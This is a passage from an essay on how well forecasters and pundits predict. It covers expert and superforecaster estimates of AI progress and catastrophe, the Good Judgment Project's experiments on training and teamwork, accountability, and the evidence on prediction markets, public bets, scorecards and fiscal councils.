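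One reader commented on these results that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That failure is some evidence against the argument, but the sceptics had earned their records mostly on political questions, and they doubted in general that long theoretical arguments are useful for forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so people's views of the risk may depend partly on whom they trust.

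### When opponents agree about the sign but not the danger

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar method in a 2025 pilot with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by how much extra computing power older methods would need to match a newer model. These were the median answers:

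| Question | AI forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress triple in speed? | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Will an extreme event follow, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year? | over 18% for each of four events | under 0.5% for each |

The condition about month-long projects cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5, so evidence of that ability would settle most of the disagreement about speed. The AI forecasters' estimates hardly changed, and they may already have expected AI to have that ability. But the AI forecasters and the superforecasters still disagreed about the extreme events when METR asked them to assume that progress had sped up tenfold. Many of the AI forecasters took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI had become as capable as people, while superforecasters expected physical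 limits and human intervention to prevent most of the damage.

The pilot included only 18 people, so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but it shows that a warning sign could test the worried forecasters' prediction that AI research will speed up. If it does speed up as they expect, sceptics can still reasonably doubt that disaster follows.

A warning sign must also be precise enough to score without becoming trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave this a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but thought it had little relevance to policy because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams.

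### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

Researchers can also reward forecasters for predicting what other capable forecasters will say. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used this method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that would take too long to resolve. It should produce honest forecasts if forecasters can best guess what careful people will conclude by thinking carefully about the question themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies.

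Some researchers doubt that scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's estimates works for AI catastrophe, where thinking harder may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters can also now look up the last tournament's results. Suppose someone privately puts the risk at 0.5% but knows that the experts' published median was 3% and expects it to stay there. She will score best by answering 3%. If everyone reasons like this, the estimates will converge and look more reliable, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

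Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its new expert panel what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress, from three written scenarios, as the best description of the world in 2030. The average answer was 23%, but the institute reported this as the chance that the average member gave to rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its report after critics noticed the difference.

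The two questions can have very different answers. A panellist might give rapid progress a 12% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then predict an average share of about 23%, nearly twice her own probability. Some panellists probably also misread the question, so nobody can tell from their answers what they believed.

The institute had good reason to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. A better survey would have asked each panellist for both her own probability and her prediction of the vote. The error affected one of 18 questions, so it has little effect on the panel's other results.

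### What the expert panel forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came about a year later. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

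By June 2026 the panellists expected AI to be more important than they had before, though most had not changed their views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, then did so again nine months later. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half.

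In the same survey, the experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had already made most of the progress the experts expected for the year.

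The panel has also forecast the risk of catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

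| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By 2030 people should know which column is closer to reality, but that won't show whether the numbers in it are right. It could still stop some people from misunderstanding each other. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 10% may agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

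Smaller disasters are a better test of these warnings. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that date. Several such disasters would be evidence that AI is hard to control, but they might also, as some panellists expected, prompt precautions that make a larger one less likely.

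### When a false alarm counts against the person who raised it

In Aesop's fable, villagers stop listening to a shepherd boy who keeps crying wolf, and then a wolf comes. They were right to trust the boy less, but his false alarms were poor evidence about whether a wolf would come. Critics sometimes accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf too. How much a failed warning should count against them depends on the probability and the date they gave.

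Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against someone who had given one a 90% chance in that time than against someone who had said 10%. A sceptic who said 1% gave those quiet years a 99% chance, which is about ten times the chance implied by a 90% forecast, twice that implied by a 50% forecast, and only 1.1 times that implied by a 10% forecast. People who said 10% expected to be safe, and it can make sense to warn of a disaster that probably won't happen, as it can with storms. Critics should also check what the warner said, since newspapers treated *AI 2027* as a firmer forecast than it was.

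Failed warnings are stronger evidence against a forecaster when there are many of them. If a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 10% chance, her estimates imply only a 12% chance that none will happen. For a sceptic who gives each a 1% chance, that figure is 82%. If none happens, the result favours the sceptic's estimates by nearly seven to one.

*Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, contains a warning that could fail in this way. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks are independent, these answers imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes. If the risks would all strike together, the chance could be little more than 10%.

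LEAP's experts implied only about a 15% chance by 2031, although their question required just 50 deaths or the same financial loss. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the 272 experts' estimates, unless they thought the risks were closely linked. But people could argue for years about whether AI had done intangible harm on that scale.

The 272 experts also assumed business as usual, so if governments pass strict new laws, the experts can say that their conditions never held, as Tetlock's experts often did. This excuse is more convincing if the forecaster said in advance which measures would reduce the risk, and by how much. Even then, business as usual is hard to define for AI. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, companies already try to make their AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

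People who give no date or probability can't be proved wrong, but they can still show whether they respond to evidence. Anyone who would become more worried if a warning sign appeared should become at least slightly less worried if it doesn't. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration said they would be less concerned if nobody had found the dangerous abilities that METR was testing for by 2030. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of such abilities would change their minds, so they should become more worried if researchers find any.

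## Whether tournaments, training and feedback make forecasters more accurate

Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within months, though not on human extinction. The best-known test of whether such practice makes them more accurate is a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes IARPA as partly a response to the mistaken, high-confidence intelligence in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

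Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions that mattered to the agencies, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, won. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, write that the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other groups.

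The project also ran experiments on its volunteers to test what improved accuracy, which the win alone doesn't show. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on the first two years. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive either no training or one of two 45-minute courses. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25.

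All the volunteers had a university degree and had taken about two hours of tests. They earned $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, but they could see their own Brier scores and a leaderboard of the best forecasters. Since everyone got this feedback, the experiments measure the effect of adding training and teamwork to feedback, not the effect of feedback alone.

### What an hour of training adds

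One of the courses taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. The other taught them about probability, including comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things happen before considering the details of a case. Chang and colleagues apply this to Iraq. About 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. An analyst who started from those figures would have needed very strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons.

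Chang and colleagues tracked the effect of training over all four years of the project. The project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so the published scores are halved below to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 (probability course) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
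| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

These gains are modest but impressive for a course that took less than an hour. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% about everything scores 0.21. To score 0.19, she would have to say about 75% and be right that often. The figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so they provide little evidence of how training affects people who lose interest.

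It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than others. The political science training, such as advice to study the most powerful people involved, made no measurable difference. But forecasters chose which principles to apply, and comparison classes may be easiest to find for questions that are easy to forecast.

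A year of experience did not help much without training. In 2013–14, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.18, which was worse than the 0.165 scored by untrained newcomers. The project had moved its best forecasters into separate teams, which made the remaining veterans look slightly worse, but they should still have been ahead if seeing their own scores for a year were enough to make them good forecasters. Forecasters who revised their answers more often were more accurate, though this may be because they were more diligent.

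Even good forecasters can do badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, and a pundit who had always expected a clash would have scored better than any of them.

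### Teams and superforecasters

In the second year Mellers and colleagues compared people working alone with people in teams of up to 15. They also took the 60 best forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. These are the average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, again halved:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
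|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Teamwork helped more than training, especially as a question neared its close, after members had time to share news and criticise each other's reasoning. In the first year, people who could see other forecasts without discussing them did better than those who worked alone but worse than the teams. Training and teamwork still helped after the researchers allowed for how early and how often people forecast.

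The superforecasters' scores are the most striking, but they are weaker evidence about how to improve accuracy. Mellers and colleagues selected these people because they were already good forecasters. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, versus 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project did not randomly assign half of its top performers to stay in their original groups, so nobody can tell how much they gained from working together.

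The second-year results of the top 2% of forecasters show that skill exists. They kept all of their first-year lead, when they should have kept only about half if luck had caused half of the variation in first-year scores. Either luck played a small part or working in elite teams made up for the lead they would otherwise have lost. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that this happened two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also reports that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants over two years. Traits associated with that skill included intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

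Most of the volunteers were still overconfident. In the first two years, forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, and those made late were right about 90% of the time.

### Averaging without better forecasters

A group can become more accurate even if none of its members does. Suppose two people give an event a 50% and a 90% chance. If it happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, but the average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.25 and 0.81, an average of 0.53, but 70% scores 0.49. Averaging the forecasts gains 0.04 either way. In general,

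score of the average forecast = average of the scores − variance of the forecasts

so averaging helps most when people disagree.

The project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters than others, and more to recent forecasts. It then moved the result away from 50%, a step researchers call extremizing. This makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that takes her to 70%. Someone who had both pieces should say 84%, because odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by odds of 7 to 3 are 49 to 9, but the plain average is still 70%. If the two had read the same article instead, 70% would be right and extremizing to 84% would be overconfident.

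*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's success to this kind of averaging, along with training, teamwork and the selection of top talent. Training may add little once a formula has combined everyone's answers. In one fourth-year comparison, the average forecast of a trained group scored 0.14 and that of an untrained group 0.135, too small a difference to mean anything. But averaging doesn't help someone who follows a single columnist, so the 6% to 12% that individuals gained from training is a better guide to what training might do for a pundit.

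### Whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

The project is famous for the claim that its top forecasters, without access to classified information, beat intelligence analysts by about 30%. David Ignatius reported the figure in *The Washington Post* in November 2013, citing a participant in the project, and nobody has published the data behind it.

The closest available data come from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the project with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. Over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. Ignatius can't have taken his figure from the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when he wrote.

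Nor did the study compare superforecasters with analysts. The project's method combined superforecasters with a much larger number of ordinary forecasters, then weighted and extremized their answers. The research firm Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, points out that the result therefore depends on how each side combined its forecasts:

| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
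|---|---|
| Weighted and extremized average | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About as accurate |
| Plain average | Notably less accurate |

Goldstein and his colleagues chose the project's best method after seeing the results, which could exaggerate its lead, though several other methods came within 2% of it. The analysts' market also seems to have had little trading, which makes a market less accurate. A reader of Arb's review noted that analysts are specialists, so some may have been forecasting outside their field, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

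Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that the study has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and say that imprecise wording on their company's website added to the confusion. The fairest comparison is between the two markets, where volunteers without secret information did remarkably well, roughly matching analysts who had it.

There is little other evidence that skilled forecasters beat experts. Arb found few studies that compared them, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

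### Judging the method or the result

An employer can hold forecasters accountable for process, by asking them to justify how they reached a forecast, or for outcome, by checking whether the forecast was right. Intelligence agencies have mostly preferred process. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* lists eight standards that US agencies set for analysts in 2007. Seven concern matters such as sources, logic and relevance. The eighth covers accuracy but makes allowances for missing information. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the agencies resist measuring accuracy at all and would rather have reviewers criticise the analysis.

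There are reasonable arguments for judging analysts on how they reason, not only on their results. An analyst who reasons well can still be unlucky, and people judged only on results may find ways to cheat. When managers at the food company Heinz could earn bonuses only if profits rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments to make profits look steady. A forecaster could similarly improve her average by answering more easy questions. But analysts judged on their process can end up spending their effort on looking rigorous.

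Laboratory research long favoured holding people accountable for their methods rather than their results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed studies of when accountability improves judgment, makes no difference or makes biases worse. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites experiments in which people who had to justify their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to put more money into failing investments. However, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that the advantage of process accountability disappeared on more complex tasks.

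Laboratory experiments may also have overstated the benefit of judging people by their methods. Patil and colleagues note that participants usually didn't know which methods their judges would approve of, so they had to think about every objection. Employees generally do know, and can follow the approved method whether or not it works.

The Good Judgment researchers tested this in the tournament's fourth year, when they randomly assigned forecasters to three kinds of accountability for ten months. Everyone in these groups had the same training. The outcome group got Brier scores. The process group got marks for habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and for how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A mixed group answered equally for both. The researchers also recorded how often someone who read an explanation then changed a forecast. The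 Brier scores below are for each group's average forecast, on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its lead grew during the year. Among individuals the difference was much smaller, about 0.01. But the process group wrote more persuasive explanations, and readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from each other might therefore reasonably choose the mixed system, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

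Another group, which was not held accountable for process or outcome, scored 0.205. This is the tournament's most direct evidence that accountability itself improves accuracy, but it is not strong. The researchers recruited that group separately and gave them no training, so they may have been worse forecasters to begin with.

Accountability can also fail in politics, where pundits work. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that it generally didn't improve judgment on politically charged tasks or tasks that involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability bring no benefit. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect, whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure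 to defend what they have already said or done. A partisan commentator knows his audience's views and has years of columns to defend, so having to justify himself to that audience may make him better at justification without making him more accurate.

### Why weather forecasters became well calibrated

Weather forecasters work under much better conditions because they repeatedly get quick, clear feedback, which Gardner and Tetlock credit for their good calibration. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain for tomorrow learns in a day or so whether it rained, then forecasts again on a question with the same wording.

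Frequent forecasts make overconfidence easy to detect. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain once a week for a year, and it rains on 36 of those 52 days, or about 70%. If her forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of a result that bad would be about one in 30,000, so she and her employer would know by the end of the year that she was overconfident. A pundit who says 90% four times a year and is right three times has given almost no evidence either way, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of the four about 34% of the time.

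Someone also has to score the forecasts. Glenn Brier published his scoring rule in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950 to check weather forecasts that gave probabilities. The US National Weather Service has given the public chances of rain since the 1960s and checks them against the actual weather. Television stations forecast the same weather and learn the outcome just as quickly, but those in Kansas City kept no long-term records and were badly calibrated. Quick, clear outcomes seem to do little to improve accuracy if a forecaster's employer cares more about something else.

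Most public commentary lacks all of this. Pundits move from one subject to another, so they may learn little about a war from a mistake they made about an election. Many of their claims have no date or probability, and hardly any editors score the rest. A newspaper could copy part of the weather service's system by asking each columnist for a probability on the same ten questions every month, but its columnists would still have far fewer outcomes to learn from than weather forecasters do, and would wait longer for them.

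### Longer forecasts and unwilling pundits

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years, and none for more than 418. Skill at such short-range forecasts may not carry over to predictions about the next decade. Early results from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity are discouraging, because the superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress over a few years. Feedback on a 30-year forecast would come too late in most forecasters' careers to improve their accuracy.

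The benefits of training may also depend on the setting. They lasted through each tournament year of eight to ten months, but throughout that time the forecasters were answering questions, seeing their scores and competing for a place on the leaderboard. A columnist who took the same course would have none of these reminders at her newspaper, and her readers might prefer her to sound as certain as she did before.

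The evidence also comes from volunteers who were curious enough to take two hours of tests before they started. A famous commentator required to take part might learn as much as they did, or might put more effort into explaining away the scores.

*A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) reports that intelligence agencies have struggled to build crowd forecasts into their analysis, despite sponsoring such work for a decade. In Britain, civil servants, intelligence staff, diplomats and academics use a government website to forecast geopolitical events and check their accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* contrasts them with columnists, few of whom remind readers of last year's predictions. The site's users forecast anonymously, which makes it easier to be honest and to admit mistakes. Pundits can't do the same, because their careers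 depend on being known by name.

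## Whether markets, bets, scorecards and watchdogs make forecasters more accurate

Pundits have to work under their own names, but other people can bet against them, score them or publish better forecasts of the same events. Any of these might produce accurate forecasts without making pundits more accurate, because a columnist can ignore the betting odds on the election she is writing about.

### Prediction markets inside companies

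Companies are a good place to compare markets with experts, because both can forecast the same sales figures at the same time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials forecast sales, deadlines and economic figures. The markets beat the experts at all three. An earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), identifies the third company as Koch Industries and gives these comparisons:

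| Company and subject | What the market competed with | Reduction in average squared error | Chance of so large a gap if both were equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | A formal expert forecast | 26% | 10% |
| Google, demand for its products | Ranges an expert had set | 27% | under 0.01% |
| Koch, economic figures | Ranges an expert had set | 8% | 0.2% |
| Koch, economic figures | A threshold an expert had set | 9% | 0.2% |

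Only Ford's experts made a formal forecast, and the result of that comparison is the most likely to be due to luck. At Google and Koch, someone divided the possible results into ranges meant to be equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out a forecast from those ranges. The people who set the ranges may not have tried very hard.

The Google and Ford markets were biased at first. Google's traders were too optimistic about deadlines, especially when they or their friends worked on the project. By the end of the period studied, the biases had mostly disappeared from Google's markets and Ford's sales markets, partly because traders learned from experience and partly because bad traders stopped trading. So markets can make individual forecasters more accurate, at least when those forecasters trade often and see the results. Markets also push out people who keep losing, which punditry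 rarely does.

A market can also change a decision. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a senior post, and that employees had bet heavily against the hire. Google changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have had defensible reasons, since a market that reveals a coming failure to employees can give them inside information about the company's shares.

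Most companies that try these markets drop them. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, report that Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its academic partners left, and an early Google market when its main supporters left. They are much surer that companies abandon the markets than of why. One possible reason is that even a 20% improvement in decisions would be too small to notice during a trial.

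### Prediction markets in elections

In the 2024 US presidential race, the public markets Kalshi and Polymarket were more accurate than every poll-based model of the national result, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). The models did better on some other questions. Someone who trusted FiveThirtyEight's odds on which party would control the House of Representatives could have made 32 cents per dollar by betting against Kalshi's prices. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were also less accurate.

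But a single presidential election is weak evidence. On election night, contracts on Donald Trump traded at about 62 cents, while the best-known poll models put his chances at about 50%. Trump won, so the market's Brier score was about 0.14 and the models' was about 0.25. If he had lost, the market's score would have been about 0.38 and the models' would still have been about 0.25.

In the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight's poll model was more accurate than two market sites. Readers of the essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* compared the odds forecasters had given of a Clinton victory. FiveThirtyEight gave 68% the night before, the two market sites gave 83% and 91% in October, and the Princeton Election Consortium gave 99%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.46, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.98 respectively. However, the forecasts were made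 on different dates, and one of the market sites, PredictIt, capped stakes at $850 per contract, which discouraged people from correcting bad prices.

Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets, including many outside the presidential race, during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports their finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. This doesn't establish that Polymarket's prices were worse, because a site that listed only events with a 67% chance and priced every one perfectly would also be right 67% of the time. Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, which is stronger evidence of mispricing because at most one of those prices can be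 the best estimate.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses 353 million trades to check calibration directly, and finds that prices in political markets are too close to 50%. A political event priced at 70 cents has therefore happened more than 70% of the time. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, were overconfident, so a pundit who used the market's price as a forecast would probably become less so.

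### Market odds in the news

Pundits now see prediction-market odds often. CNN and CNBC agreed in December 2025 to use Kalshi's odds in their coverage, and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, made a similar deal with Polymarket the next month. One reader of the essay argued that markets had already improved journalism, because news outlets no longer give a candidate a 99% chance in close races. Another replied that pollsters had fixed the problem themselves by accounting for correlated polling errors across states. Nobody appears to have measured whether commentators on these networks forecast better since the deals.

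The deals could also mislead viewers. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that Polymarket, the most widely cited exchange, came last in Clinton and Huang's comparison, and that a badly calibrated market can still influence people. A campaign might buy its own candidate's contracts so that a presenter reads out better odds. Economists answer that better-informed traders can profit by betting against the campaign, and that their trades will push the price back. This correction happens only if enough informed people are free to trade, which is doubtful in a small market.

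Gamblers can also interfere with the event they bet on or with the reporting of it. Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist, received death threats after he accurately reported a missile attack, because his report meant some Polymarket users would lose their bets. Investigators have also looked into whether someone tampered with an airport thermometer that decided a bet on the weather. A more accurate market wouldn't solve this problem, since gamblers who do this are trying to change the record that decides who was right.

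### What public bets reveal

As Hanson argued, a public bet forces both sides to define their disagreement and leaves a record of who was right. If the bettors want the money more than the publicity, the odds also show how sure each of them must be, as they did in Daniel Litt's bet on AI and mathematics.

Losing even a famous public bet may do little harm to a forecaster's reputation. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine from overpopulation, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose the metals. All five became cheaper after inflation, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich kept his public profile and went on issuing similar warnings. Simon had some luck. Katherine Kiel and colleagues later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since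 1900.

Many forecasters can't or won't bet. Some object to gambling on religious grounds, and some can't afford a stake large enough to impress anyone. A rich commentator, by contrast, may treat a lost bet as cheap advertising. Employers may also disapprove of betting. In 2012 Nate Silver, whose blog *The New York Times* then hosted, offered the television presenter Joe Scarborough a $1,000 bet for charity on the presidential election, and the newspaper's public editor criticised him for it.

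Prediction markets also work badly for catastrophes, because the winners may be unable to use the money. Suppose a nuclear attack has a 4% chance, and money becomes worthless in a quarter of those cases. Traders care only about outcomes in which money keeps its value. Those have a total probability of 99%, including 3 percentage points for an attack, so traders will price an attack at about 3%. The sensible price for a bet on human extinction is zero, however high the risk.

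Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, but paying them in advance solves this problem. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so anyone happy to borrow at that rate could accept the terms without being worried about AI.

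### Scorecards and fact-checkers

Anyone can score a pundit's predictions without the pundit's consent. In 2011 students at Hamilton College in New York State published scores for 472 predictions by 26 American columnists, politicians and television commentators. The economist Paul Krugman came first and the conservative columnist Cal Thomas came last. Both were still writing columns a decade later. The scores were based on an average of 18 predictions per person, too few to reliably tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so editors had some reason to ignore them.

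No published study appears to show that a pundit became more accurate, or lost work, because someone published his record. The AI Forecast Ledger can't be used to test this, because each of the five forecasts it had graded by September 2026 came from a different person.

The closest good experiment was on politicians. Before the 2012 elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random third of 1,169 state legislators in nine US states. The letters warned that a false statement could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election if the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact caught it. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2015 that 1.0% of the legislators who were sent letters later received a bad rating from PolitiFact or had their accuracy questioned in the media, compared with 2.7% of the others. The relative drop is large, but only about 25 legislators across both groups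 were rated badly or had their accuracy questioned.

A similar letter might have less effect on pundits. A fact-checker can rate a false claim about last year's budget within days, but a false forecast may take years to fail, and by then the warning has worn off. Legislators also face an election on a known date, whereas pundits risk losing only their audience, which seldom checks their forecasts. Pundits can also avoid bad scores by being vague, so an experiment would have to count both how many checkable predictions they made and how many came true.

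### Independent fiscal councils

Governments have long had a reason to publish optimistic forecasts. If a finance minister predicts strong growth, she can promise higher spending or lower taxes without appearing to borrow more. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) studied official forecasts in 33 countries and found that they overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

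An independent fiscal council is a public body that makes or checks such forecasts without taking orders from ministers. Unlike a scorecard, it can change a forecast before anyone uses it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts behind the budget since 2010. Since 2013, EU law has required euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body produces or endorses.

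Removing a bias helps, but only up to a point, because

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that three-year forecasts are too optimistic by 1.5 points on average, as in Frankel's data, and that their errors also vary unpredictably around that average, typically by 2 points. The typical error is then the square root of 2.25 + 4, or 2.5 points. A council that removed all the bias would reduce the typical error to 2 points, and reducing it further would require better economics. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has no budget of its own to promote, still overestimated the growth of British productivity for years.

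Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that countries with a fiscal council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. This is some of the best evidence that a watchdog improves official forecasting, but it doesn't establish that the councils were responsible. Governments that care about honest budgets are more likely to create a council. Many countries also created theirs soon after the 2008 financial crisis, when forecast errors had been unusually large and would probably have fallen anyway. And a government can make its forecast come true by cutting spending at the end of the year.

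Councils also depend on powers that nobody has over pundits, such as Parliament's power to require a minister to use an independent forecast or explain why she hasn't.

### AI systems as forecasters

An independent forecast used to require a team of experts or a busy market, but AI has made one much cheaper. When Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a commercial system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, the system consulted 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% within five minutes, for $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

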